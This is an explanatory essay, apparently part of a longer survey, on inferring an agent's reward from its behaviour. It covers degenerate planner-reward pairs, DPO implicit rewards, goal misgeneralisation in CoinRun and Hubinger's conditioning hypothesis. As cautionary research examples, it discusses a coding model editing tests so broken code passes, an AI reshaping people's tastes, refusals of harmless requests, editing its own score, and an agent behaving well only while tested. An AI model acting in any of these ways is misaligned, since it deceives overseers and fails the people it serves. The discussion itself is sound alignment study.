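The observer knows the environment and the agent's entire policy, and can therefore predict everything the agent will do. Even so, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner maps that reward to $\pi$. One example is the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's three routes score 0, 1 and 2 in all weather, but the robot wrongly expects the third route to flood when it rains. It takes the third route on dry days and the second on wet days. The table lists five pairs that fit this behaviour, and what a perfect planner would do with the reward from each pair.

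| Planner | Reward | A perfect planner with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: seeks the best score but wrongly expects floods | 0, 1 and 2 for the three routes | Always takes the third route |
| Indifferent: follows the robot's usual rule whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Does anything |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the robot does, otherwise 0 | Copies the robot, including its mistake |
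| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the robot does, otherwise 0 | Does anything the robot would not do |
| Intended planner, negated: treats each reward as its opposite | 0, −1 and −2 for the three routes | Always takes the first route |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. All five pairs predict the same trips, but their rewards lead to different behavior when given to a different planner. People usually infer a reward in order to give it to a different planner, since an assistant should serve a person's goals better than the person can alone.

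When the planner is known, a new environment or discount can resolve some of the remaining ambiguity, but it does not help here because an observer can extend each of the five pairs to fit whatever the robot does next.

The choice of pair also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a misleading advertisement makes someone buy a product. One pair describes a rational buyer whose taste has changed, and another describes a buyer with the same taste as before whose judgement was overridden by the advertisement. An AI system that used the first pair could score well by giving people tastes that are easy to satisfy.

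Economists face a similar choice when they judge what would make people better off. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024) gives an example in which the same data on choices between two goods could come from either of two populations. In one, everyone chooses rationally, but half the people would give up a lot of one good for the other and half would give up only a little. In the other, everyone has the same moderate tastes, but half of them choose irrationally. Policies that suit the first population may not suit the second.

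### How costly the wrong reward can be

The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the same reward. Let $V_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$. Negating the reward negates every return, so the regrets of a policy under $R$ and $-R$ have a fixed sum:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_R(\pi) + \mathrm{Reg}_{-R}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} V_R(\pi').$$

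The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under $R$. At least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of it. Applying this to the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies gives the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use: whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

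Suppose an assistant does not know whether the scores of three routes are 0, 1 and 2 or the negatives of those numbers. Taking the third route gives a regret of 0 or 2, while taking the second guarantees a regret of 1, half the worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example, in which only one of two states yields reward and the agent does not know which. Without discounting, the agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable reward.

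The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose observed reward may be an arbitrary distortion of the true one. The bound requires that every reward and its mirror image remain possible, and it concerns only the worst case. An assistant that is 99% sure the scores are positive can take the third route with an expected regret of 0.02, so the bound matters only if the observer has no good reason to think some pairs are more likely than others.

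### Why short descriptions do not settle it

Description length can help distinguish a chess program from a twitching robot, so it might also pick out the right planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair.

Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the policy produces the policy, so the shortest such pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward or one whose reward is 1 for the action the policy takes and 0 for any other. These degenerate pairs are therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant. The negated pair needs only two more minus signs than the intended pair, so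 the two are about the same length.

Even a small constant difference in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit. A pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less probable. If the intended pair were the shortest way to produce the behaviour, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer and the observer could choose correctly. Simplicity favours a degenerate pair only if the intended pair is longer, as Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture.

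One of their arguments is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner must specify how strong this effect is for each product and person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the behaviour is just as complicated, so the shortest description of it might still include a complicated planner.

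Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, more persuasively, that the intended pair contains information that the behaviour lacks, namely how far each action falls short of the agent's goals. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, no action ever falls short. This information would add little to the length of the pair's description if a short recipe could extract it from the behaviour, but people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding such a recipe. They count this as evidence, though not proof, that none exists.

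The argument does not undermine physics, even though one could also split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event. Physicists can reject this law because it cannot predict what happens when they drop a ball from a new height. Nobody can run the matching experiment on a person, replacing the person's reward while keeping the planner fixed. Offering the person money only changes the situation, and the policy already includes the person's response.

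The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Engineers may describe the same controller as maximising a reward or minimising a cost, and neither description is reliably shorter. Someone who mistook a table of fuel costs for a reward would build a machine that wastes as much fuel as possible. Knowing whether the agent seeks high or low numbers would prevent this mistake, but the controller's behaviour does not provide that one bit of information.

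Some researchers would accept something like the indifferent planner as an accurate description of people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) attributes human behaviour to a pattern-completing network that society trains, and treats rationality as one of the norms the network learns. The paper argues that Occam's razor favours this account over theories that assume both a drive to maximise utility and a utility function. Even if that is right, an assistant that is supposed to satisfy people's preferences cannot use an explanation that doesn't include any.

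### Testing the premises

Program length again depends on the programming language. If a language abbreviates the intended pair to the single character "0", no other pair is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that conversions between pairs add little length, but they acknowledge that there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. This leaves a gap in the proof, but the gap offers little practical help, because a language in which the intended pair was very short would already contain the judgements about the agent's wants and mistakes that the observer was hoping to infer.

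Other measures of simplicity are not much better. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only the reward favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but it allows mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

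A more important premise is that the observer has only the policy. The policy includes everything the student would say, so asking the student what went wrong adds nothing to it. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that a simple explanation can treat these statements as further actions, much as voters treat a dishonest politician's speech. The theorems do not cover evidence from outside the policy, such as a brain scan, a program's source code or how a system came to exist. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one proposal of this kind, which reinterprets biases as good use of limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. They object that it assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

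### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions to infer an agent's goals, meaning assumptions about the agent's rewards or rationality that no observation of its behaviour could establish. They infer that people already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about which choices in the Allais paradox were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on human judgement must therefore decide whose judgement to use, and after how much reflection.

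Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples might be enough to teach an algorithm what a bias is. It could then make sense of psychology papers and novels, and learn much more from them. In a less hopeful scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Seeing a high number can make someone pay more for chocolate, and so can a better flavour, but only the number's effect is a bias. An algorithm might learn the labelled cases and still misclassify new ones, and greater intelligence would not help if the categories had no clear boundary. A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, since people seem more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences. This could reduce the number of assumptions needed, but the observer would still have to decide which of the two sources is more biased.

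Robot designers routinely make such assumptions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks a person for extra demonstrations focused on particular features of a task. It then treats the person as highly rational about those features and less rational about the others, while assuming that the underlying reward has not changed.

Shah and colleagues tested how much of the planner a system can learn from data. They simulated agents in 14-by-14 grid worlds. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half also made random errors. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then inferred the rewards that made the network's output match the agent's behaviour. Assuming that an agent plans the same way across tasks was not enough to identify the rewards, because an agent that minimises the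 negated rewards fits the behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore also assumed either that the observer knew the true rewards in some tasks or that the agent was close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents.

The table shows how much of the true reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred reward, averaged over all simulated agents. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal agent's actions after the walls moved.

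| Method | True reward obtained | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational planning | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that made neither assumption predicted actions best but inferred almost useless rewards, much as the theorem would suggest. Predictive accuracy was therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to infer rewards.

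Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the biases helps it. With an optimal agent, an exact planning calculation obtained 98.1% of the true reward, while the networks obtained about 87%. The exact calculation also did best with every biased agent that made no random errors. But it obtained only 8.7% with a Boltzmann-rational agent, and its average over all agents was 71.9%, below the averages of both successful learning methods. The conclusion therefore depends on how noisy the agent is, and the experiments did not include real people.

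A bias can even help an observer infer an agent's goals, if the observer understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent walks away from a hole whatever the rewards on offer, so the observer learns nothing about them from its behaviour. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward it prefers.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to illustrate how an agent's internal structure can help identify its goals. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win, given the cards, or she may want to flatter him and think she will probably lose, given his confidence. Her decision fits both explanations, but an observer who could read her reasoning step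 by step would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and whether she matched the bet because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

This works only if the observer knows what each step represents. A companion essay, also titled *Learning human preferences*, considers an observer who sees all of an agent's modules and connections but no labels. The observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or treat both modules as mere wires and everything else as action selection, which recreates the indifferent planner. Further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, narrow the options.

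A commenter on the essay argued that separating an agent's aims from its skills often shortens the description of the agent. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends, their aims change but their way of playing does not. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to have some separation of this kind, but the separation would remain if both the aims and the skills were negated. Another commenter asked what happens if no module corresponds to preferences. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* treats the division as a way of looking at an agent, similar to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system by treating it as rational. If the division is a stance of this kind, inspecting the agent's parts would not be enough to determine what it prefers.

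### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask instead how well an observer who knows an AI system's goal can predict its behaviour in new conditions. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that the observer can measure this utility. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the environment where it was observed. Grounding excludes the wishful beliefs that can result from exchanging probability for utility, but it does not determine what the system believes about conditions it has not encountered.

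In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise recoveries. Two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. Overall, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so the AI prescribes B. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The table shows how many patients in five recover, according to the data and to two causal models that fit the data exactly.

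| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Two with healthy blood pressure | 1 | 2 |
| The other three, without the second drug | 1 | 1 |
| The other three, with the second drug (first model) | 0 | 2 |
| The other three, with the second drug (second model) | 3 | 0 |

With the second drug, the first model predicts that 20% of all patients recover with A and 80% with B, while the second predicts 80% with A and 40% with B. The AI may have learned either model, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prescribe. The data show how the drug's target blood pressure is related to recovery only among patients who had that blood pressure naturally, and the other three may respond differently.

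Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the AI has no further information about the patient, the observer can rule out A if

$$P_B(\text{healthy, recovers}) > P_A(\text{healthy, recovers}) + 1 - P_A(\text{healthy}),$$

where "healthy" means naturally healthy blood pressure, and the subscript is the treatment. The left side is B's success rate if none of the other patients recover with B. The right side is A's success rate if all of them recover with A. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, so A remains possible. So does B, because reversing the roles gives 0.2 against 1.

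Suppose that 90% of patients have healthy blood pressure, and that among those patients B cures 80% and A cures 50%. The left side is 0.72 and the right side is 0.55, so B is the better choice under every grounded model, and the observer can be sure that the AI will not prescribe A. The new condition is close enough to what the AI has already seen. If only 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure, no difference in cure rates is large enough for the observer to be sure.

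Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range of possible models. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no decision can be ruled out. Weaker assumptions have milder effects. A decision can be ruled out only if another decision has a positive guaranteed advantage over it. In the example, B's guaranteed advantage over A is −0.4, and allowing the AI's predictions to be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance lowers it to −0.55.

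The AI's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Under Bellot and colleagues' definition, the AI regards a decision as fair if it believes that the outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI regards its own decisions as unfair.

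Bellot and colleagues' observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve but not what it will do next, which the observer could learn by watching the medical AI treat patients on the second drug. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything the agent will do, and no amount of watching would show what would serve the agent. Bellot and colleagues can set that problem aside because they make the strong normative assumption that the AI maximises a utility the observer can measure. They find that without any known relation between the AI's utility and the measured one, the observer cannot predict what the AI will do in new conditions. If the AI then prescribed A to patients on the second drug, the observer could not tell whether it believed the second model or wanted something other than recovery.

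## Equivalent training objectives and different trained models

Developers know the objective on which they trained a system, but they may still need to infer its goal from its behaviour. A proof that two objectives have the same optimum assumes perfect optimisation, usually over every possible policy. Real training adjusts one network on a finite set of examples, which don't determine what the network will do on other inputs. Equivalent objectives can therefore produce models that behave differently, and even a single objective can produce models with different goals.

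### The reward implicit in a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has two stages: fitting a reward model to people's comparisons, and then training the language model on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do this in one stage. They start from the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective, which is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by the normalising sum $Z$. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

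$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The log-ratio term is the implicit reward. The other term is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. A noisy judge's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels when both replies answer the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the log-ratio in place of the reward and adjust the language model until it predicts the comparisons. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the loss is

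$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The delivery robot habitually chose its three routes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ chose them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Dividing each optimal probability by the habitual one and taking the logarithm gives −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the designers' scores of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by $\log Z = 1.03$. A noisy judge using either set of numbers prefers the third route to the first 88% of the time, because the two routes differ by 2 in both sets.

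Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes neither the comparison probabilities nor the optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, such an addition can also turn any reward into a log-ratio. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore loses no information that could be learned from comparing replies to the same prompt. It can't show whether the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another, because lowering the reward of every reply to a prompt by 100 leaves the log-ratios unchanged.

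In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than a standard reinforcement learning method, and did as well or better on summaries and dialogue. Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected reply, and without this weighting the model could degenerate.

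### Next-token prediction as reward inference

Li, Xu and colleagues argue in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025) that a language model contains a reward even if it was not trained on preference data. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit. It turns these logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula that turns action values into a soft-optimal policy. If we treat the training text as the behaviour of a soft-optimal agent, finding the action values that make this behaviour most probable is the same calculation as fitting a next-token predictor, so the logits are a solution.

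The soft Bellman equation then gives the reward for each token, which is the token's value minus the value $V$ of the text it leads to:

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a) - V(s') = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_{a}\exp(f(s,a)/\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\beta$. Over a whole reply, the values cancel except at the start, so the total reward is $\alpha$ times the reply's log-probability plus a term that depends on the prompt. In other words, the reward is the log-probability with potential shaping.

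Cao and colleagues' formula for every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy has the same form, but $V$ can be chosen freely. The logits determine $V$, but the training data do not fully determine the logits. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but raises the reward of the next token by 5 and lowers the reward of the previous token by 5. *From r to Q* (2024) notes this freedom and shows that a language model is always the optimal soft action-value function for some reward. This is true even of a model with random weights, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that the model has a goal, just as a utility function that fits a twitching robot's behavior is not evidence that the robot has a goal.

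Li and colleagues' claim is more substantive because they assume the text came from experts who were soft-optimal for the reward developers want. If the model's log-probability for each token is within $\varepsilon$ of the experts', its predicted preferences between replies of $H$ tokens are off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. This bound is weak for long replies. With $\alpha = 1$ and 200 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token raises the bound to 1, the largest error possible.

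The assumption about experts is also doubtful for ordinary text. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, half of all people believe a misconception. A good predictor of what people write might then give the misconception and the truth equal probability, and so equal reward. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this tendency to reward likely statements over logically sound ones "mimetic bias".

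Li and colleagues tested the reward on pairs of replies, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward was higher for the better reply 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. Its accuracy was much higher than that model's on chat (84.7% against 71.2%) but lower on mathematics (56.7% against 62.1%). This is only indirect evidence about next-token prediction, because Qwen's developers had already trained the model on human preferences as well as text.

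The reward also depends on the model's instructions. It matched academic preferences 77% of the time with a prompt suited to academic readers, and 30% of the time with a prompt suited to entertainment. Li and colleagues present this as useful flexibility. But because each prompt produces a different reward, the weights do not contain a single one that could be called the model's goal.

### Same data, same loss, different reward models

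*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit reward models with explicit ones. An explicit reward model uses one extra layer to convert the network's internal representation of a prompt and reply to a single number. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem implies that for any ranking of replies an explicit model can produce, some implicit reward can produce the same ranking.

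The experiments used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The table shows how often each kind of reward model ranked a pair of replies correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat replies, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
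| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when only the wording changed, but the implicit models did about as well or better when the subject changed. The results therefore do not show that explicit models are better in general. Razin and colleagues do not explain why the implicit models trained on chat did so much better on mathematics and code.

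Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a controlled experiment. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly, even for new prompts. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

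The cause is how an update to one reply affects others. Suppose a model can answer "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", each with probability 0.25, and people prefer "yes" to "no". If the internal representations stay fixed, training raises the logit of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount. If each changes by 1, the four probabilities become 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20, in that order. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are 0.76, −0.24, −1.24 and −0.24. The rewards for "sure" and "nope" have fallen equally, so they don't rank one reply above the other. An explicit reward model can rank "sure" higher if its representation of "sure" is close to its representation of "yes".

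Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen one-token replies stays at exactly 50%. In longer replies, the effects need not cancel out. Making one token more likely lowers the probability of other tokens that would fit the same context, often including its synonyms, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of a good reply. The proof assumes fixed representations, but the same weakness appeared in experiments where the representations could change. Razin and colleagues also attribute the gap on new chat examples to this weakness, since those examples often express familiar content in new words.

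Another possible explanation is that training an implicit reward model is harder because it must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained both kinds of reward model from a language model with 1 billion parameters to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones. On new networks, the explicit model was right 98.0% of the time and the implicit model 99.3%. The implicit model never produced a valid cycle when asked to, even for the networks it had trained on.

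This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much more likely a reply is than under the reference policy, not how likely it is overall. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct cycle once in a billion attempts. The trained model can reward correct cycles more than incorrect ones by a margin of $5\beta$ without making them more than $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely. It could then recognise every correct cycle while producing one only about once in 7 million attempts.

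### Why reinforcement learning can outperform direct fitting

Developers often get better language models from the two-stage method than from DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that both methods reach the same policy under ideal conditions, where optimisation is exact and the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies can express. With a reference policy, the best policies must also be among those the network can represent. The extra stage can't add information about human preferences, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and then provides all the labels for the policy's new replies.

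They tested the prediction on a summarisation task. For the two-stage method, they sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. For the one-stage method, they applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. Both methods used the same optimiser, settings and number of updates, yet another language model rated the two-stage summaries as better. A round of the two-stage method also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

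Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations for the improvement over DPO. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples helped by making the optimisation easier. The improvement also persisted when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so it did not depend on a varied set of comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good output is often simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model has to learn only that routes which reach the exit without crossing walls are better than others, but a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will probably be simple. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies.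 Swamy and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size. They describe the explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than as an established cause.

Swamy and colleagues also found that implicit reward models ranked new comparisons less accurately, and they give the same explanation, that an implicit model has to learn something more complex. The Hamiltonian-cycle test counts against this part of their account, because the implicit model in that test ranked replies very well without learning to produce them. The test used one artificial task and one small model, so it shows only that a gap between recognising and producing replies does not always reduce accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still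 explain why the two methods produce policies of different quality, and suggest that DPO's reliance on particular tokens may be another cause. Explicit reward models also separated replies by wider margins, which earlier work by Razin and others found to help reinforcement learning.

Both accounts are compatible with the equivalence theorem. Many rewards fit a finite set of comparisons about equally well, and how a network computes its reward affects which one training finds. The theorem compares the best solutions under each objective and does not describe this effect.

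### The reward and the learned goal

So far, the question has been which reward a model fits or how well it performs. A further question is whether a model trained on a reward comes to pursue that reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should not assume so. In policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to fine-tune language models, each action changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

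$$R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $R$ is the reward, often after subtracting a typical value. A high reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward determines the size and direction of the change, but the model never has to observe it, predict it or represent it. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation may have been aimed at something else.

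Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can only have one. For an agent trained to eat pizza, this would mean choosing the reward signal over the pizza. The definition concerns the agent's behavior, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy gradients, in which the agent does not plan with a model of its environment. An agent does pursue predicted reward if its designers built it to predict the reward of each possible plan and carry out the best one. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Distinguishing the algorithm from the policy it produces resolves part of this dispute. The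 algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase reward, but several policies may earn the same reward in training while aiming at different things.

An early demonstration used the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

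The reward function was correct throughout, since it always rewarded getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" were equivalent in the training levels, where they had the same optimal policies, and not in the new ones. Reaching the end seems to have been easier to learn.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and varied the training levels. When the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in the level. This small change in the environments separated the two goals, much as observing an agent in a second environment can reveal its reward. Experimenters knew what to change because the game is simple, but nobody can list all the goals that fit a language model's training.

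Success rates alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. A simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin on its way. The experimenters thought the small difference might arise because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Another agent, trained by a method meant to extrapolate goals, learned to go back for coins it had missed, although it received no reward in the new levels.

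The CoinRun agent was not a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it passed up the reward. Critics of Turner's argument point to language models that hack their rewards by satisfying a faulty check without doing the task. A coding model might edit the tests so that its broken program passes. Editing the tests puts reward ahead of completing the task, but the model's goal could still be reward, passing tests, or work that looks finished.

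To distinguish these goals, an experimenter could tell the model that only failing tests will earn a reward this time. A model that wanted reward and believed the experimenter would make the tests fail, while one that wanted passing tests would not. A model that does not cheat may not want the reward, but it may also have overlooked the opportunity or expected to be caught.

### A conditioned predictor or a reward-seeking agent

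A language model starts fine-tuning as a predictor of text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", named after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under this hypothesis, the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, but it now predicts text under a particular condition, such as that a very helpful assistant wrote it. They consider this plausible but uncertain. They worry that fine-tuning could instead produce an agent that tries to get high reward, perhaps deceptively.

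They describe two ways in which fine-tuning might turn a predictor into an agent. The first assumes that the outcome depends heavily on the path training takes. To predict what people write, a model needs some ability to represent people pursuing goals. Training it to be helpful might at first make it predict a helpful person, and then strip away everything except that person's planning, which would now choose the model's own actions. The second assumes that training tends towards the simplest model that scores well. A prompted model is given its condition in the prompt, but a fine-tuned model has to store it. A detailed condition might take more space than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward, so training might favour the agent.

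With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is a Bayesian update of the pretrained model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if this held in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to keep the model a predictor. That suggestion goes further than the mathematics, which determines how likely each reply is at the optimum but not how the model computes those probabilities. An agent that gave the same probabilities on the training prompts would get the same score. For prompts that never appear in training, neither the reward nor the penalty directly constrains the model.

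In practice, training also departs from the ideal result. Fine-tuned models often settle on one way of getting high reward and neglect others that are equally good, which researchers call mode collapse. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may start refusing harmless requests. Hubinger and colleagues offer an explanation that does not assume the model is an agent. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model learns to cover a wide range of text. If human approval measures how likely a person would be to write a reply, fine-tuning penalises only replies that people would not write, and a model can avoid the penalty by giving only a few safe replies. Mode collapse is therefore evidence that training has not reached the Bayesian optimum, but only weak evidence that the model seeks reward.

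Even if the model remains a predictor, the reward may not determine what it conditions on. Rewarding a model when a camera image contains a cat amounts to conditioning on there being a cat. But if people rate images for beauty, the model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, the tastes of those particular raters, or the work of someone eager to please them. Likewise, a model trained for helpfulness could learn to predict a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful.

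These readings can agree on every training prompt but predict different behaviour elsewhere. The table compares three of them for an assistant trained on raters' approval.

| New situation | Predicts a helpful author | Predicts an author who wants approval | Seeks reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater has a false belief | Corrects it | Agrees with it | Agrees with it |
| Nobody will rate the reply | Helps as before | May make less effort | Helps only if that could bring reward later |
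| The prompt describes a different author | Writes as that author would | Writes as that author would | Adopts the role only as far as that earns reward |
| The assistant can edit its own score | Leaves it alone | May edit it, if such an author would | Edits it, if it expects to get away with it |

A model that agrees with a mistaken rater could be either an agent or a predictor of someone eager to please. Changing the prompt is a better test, because a predictor conditioned on a different prompt should behave differently. Hubinger and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a new prompt to stop an agent from pursuing its objective.

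The test can still misclassify either kind of model. If the predictor still predicts an AI that seeks reward under a new prompt, it will behave much like the agent. An agent that knows developers are testing it has a reason to behave like a predictor until the test ends. To tell the two apart, developers would need evidence from inside the network as well as from its replies.

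## Evidence for what a trained system wants

To collect evidence that a model seeks reward, or that it predicts what a helpful author would write, researchers first need to know what would make either description correct. Philosophers disagree about this, and their answers have different implications for rewritten versions of a goal.

### What makes a goal description correct

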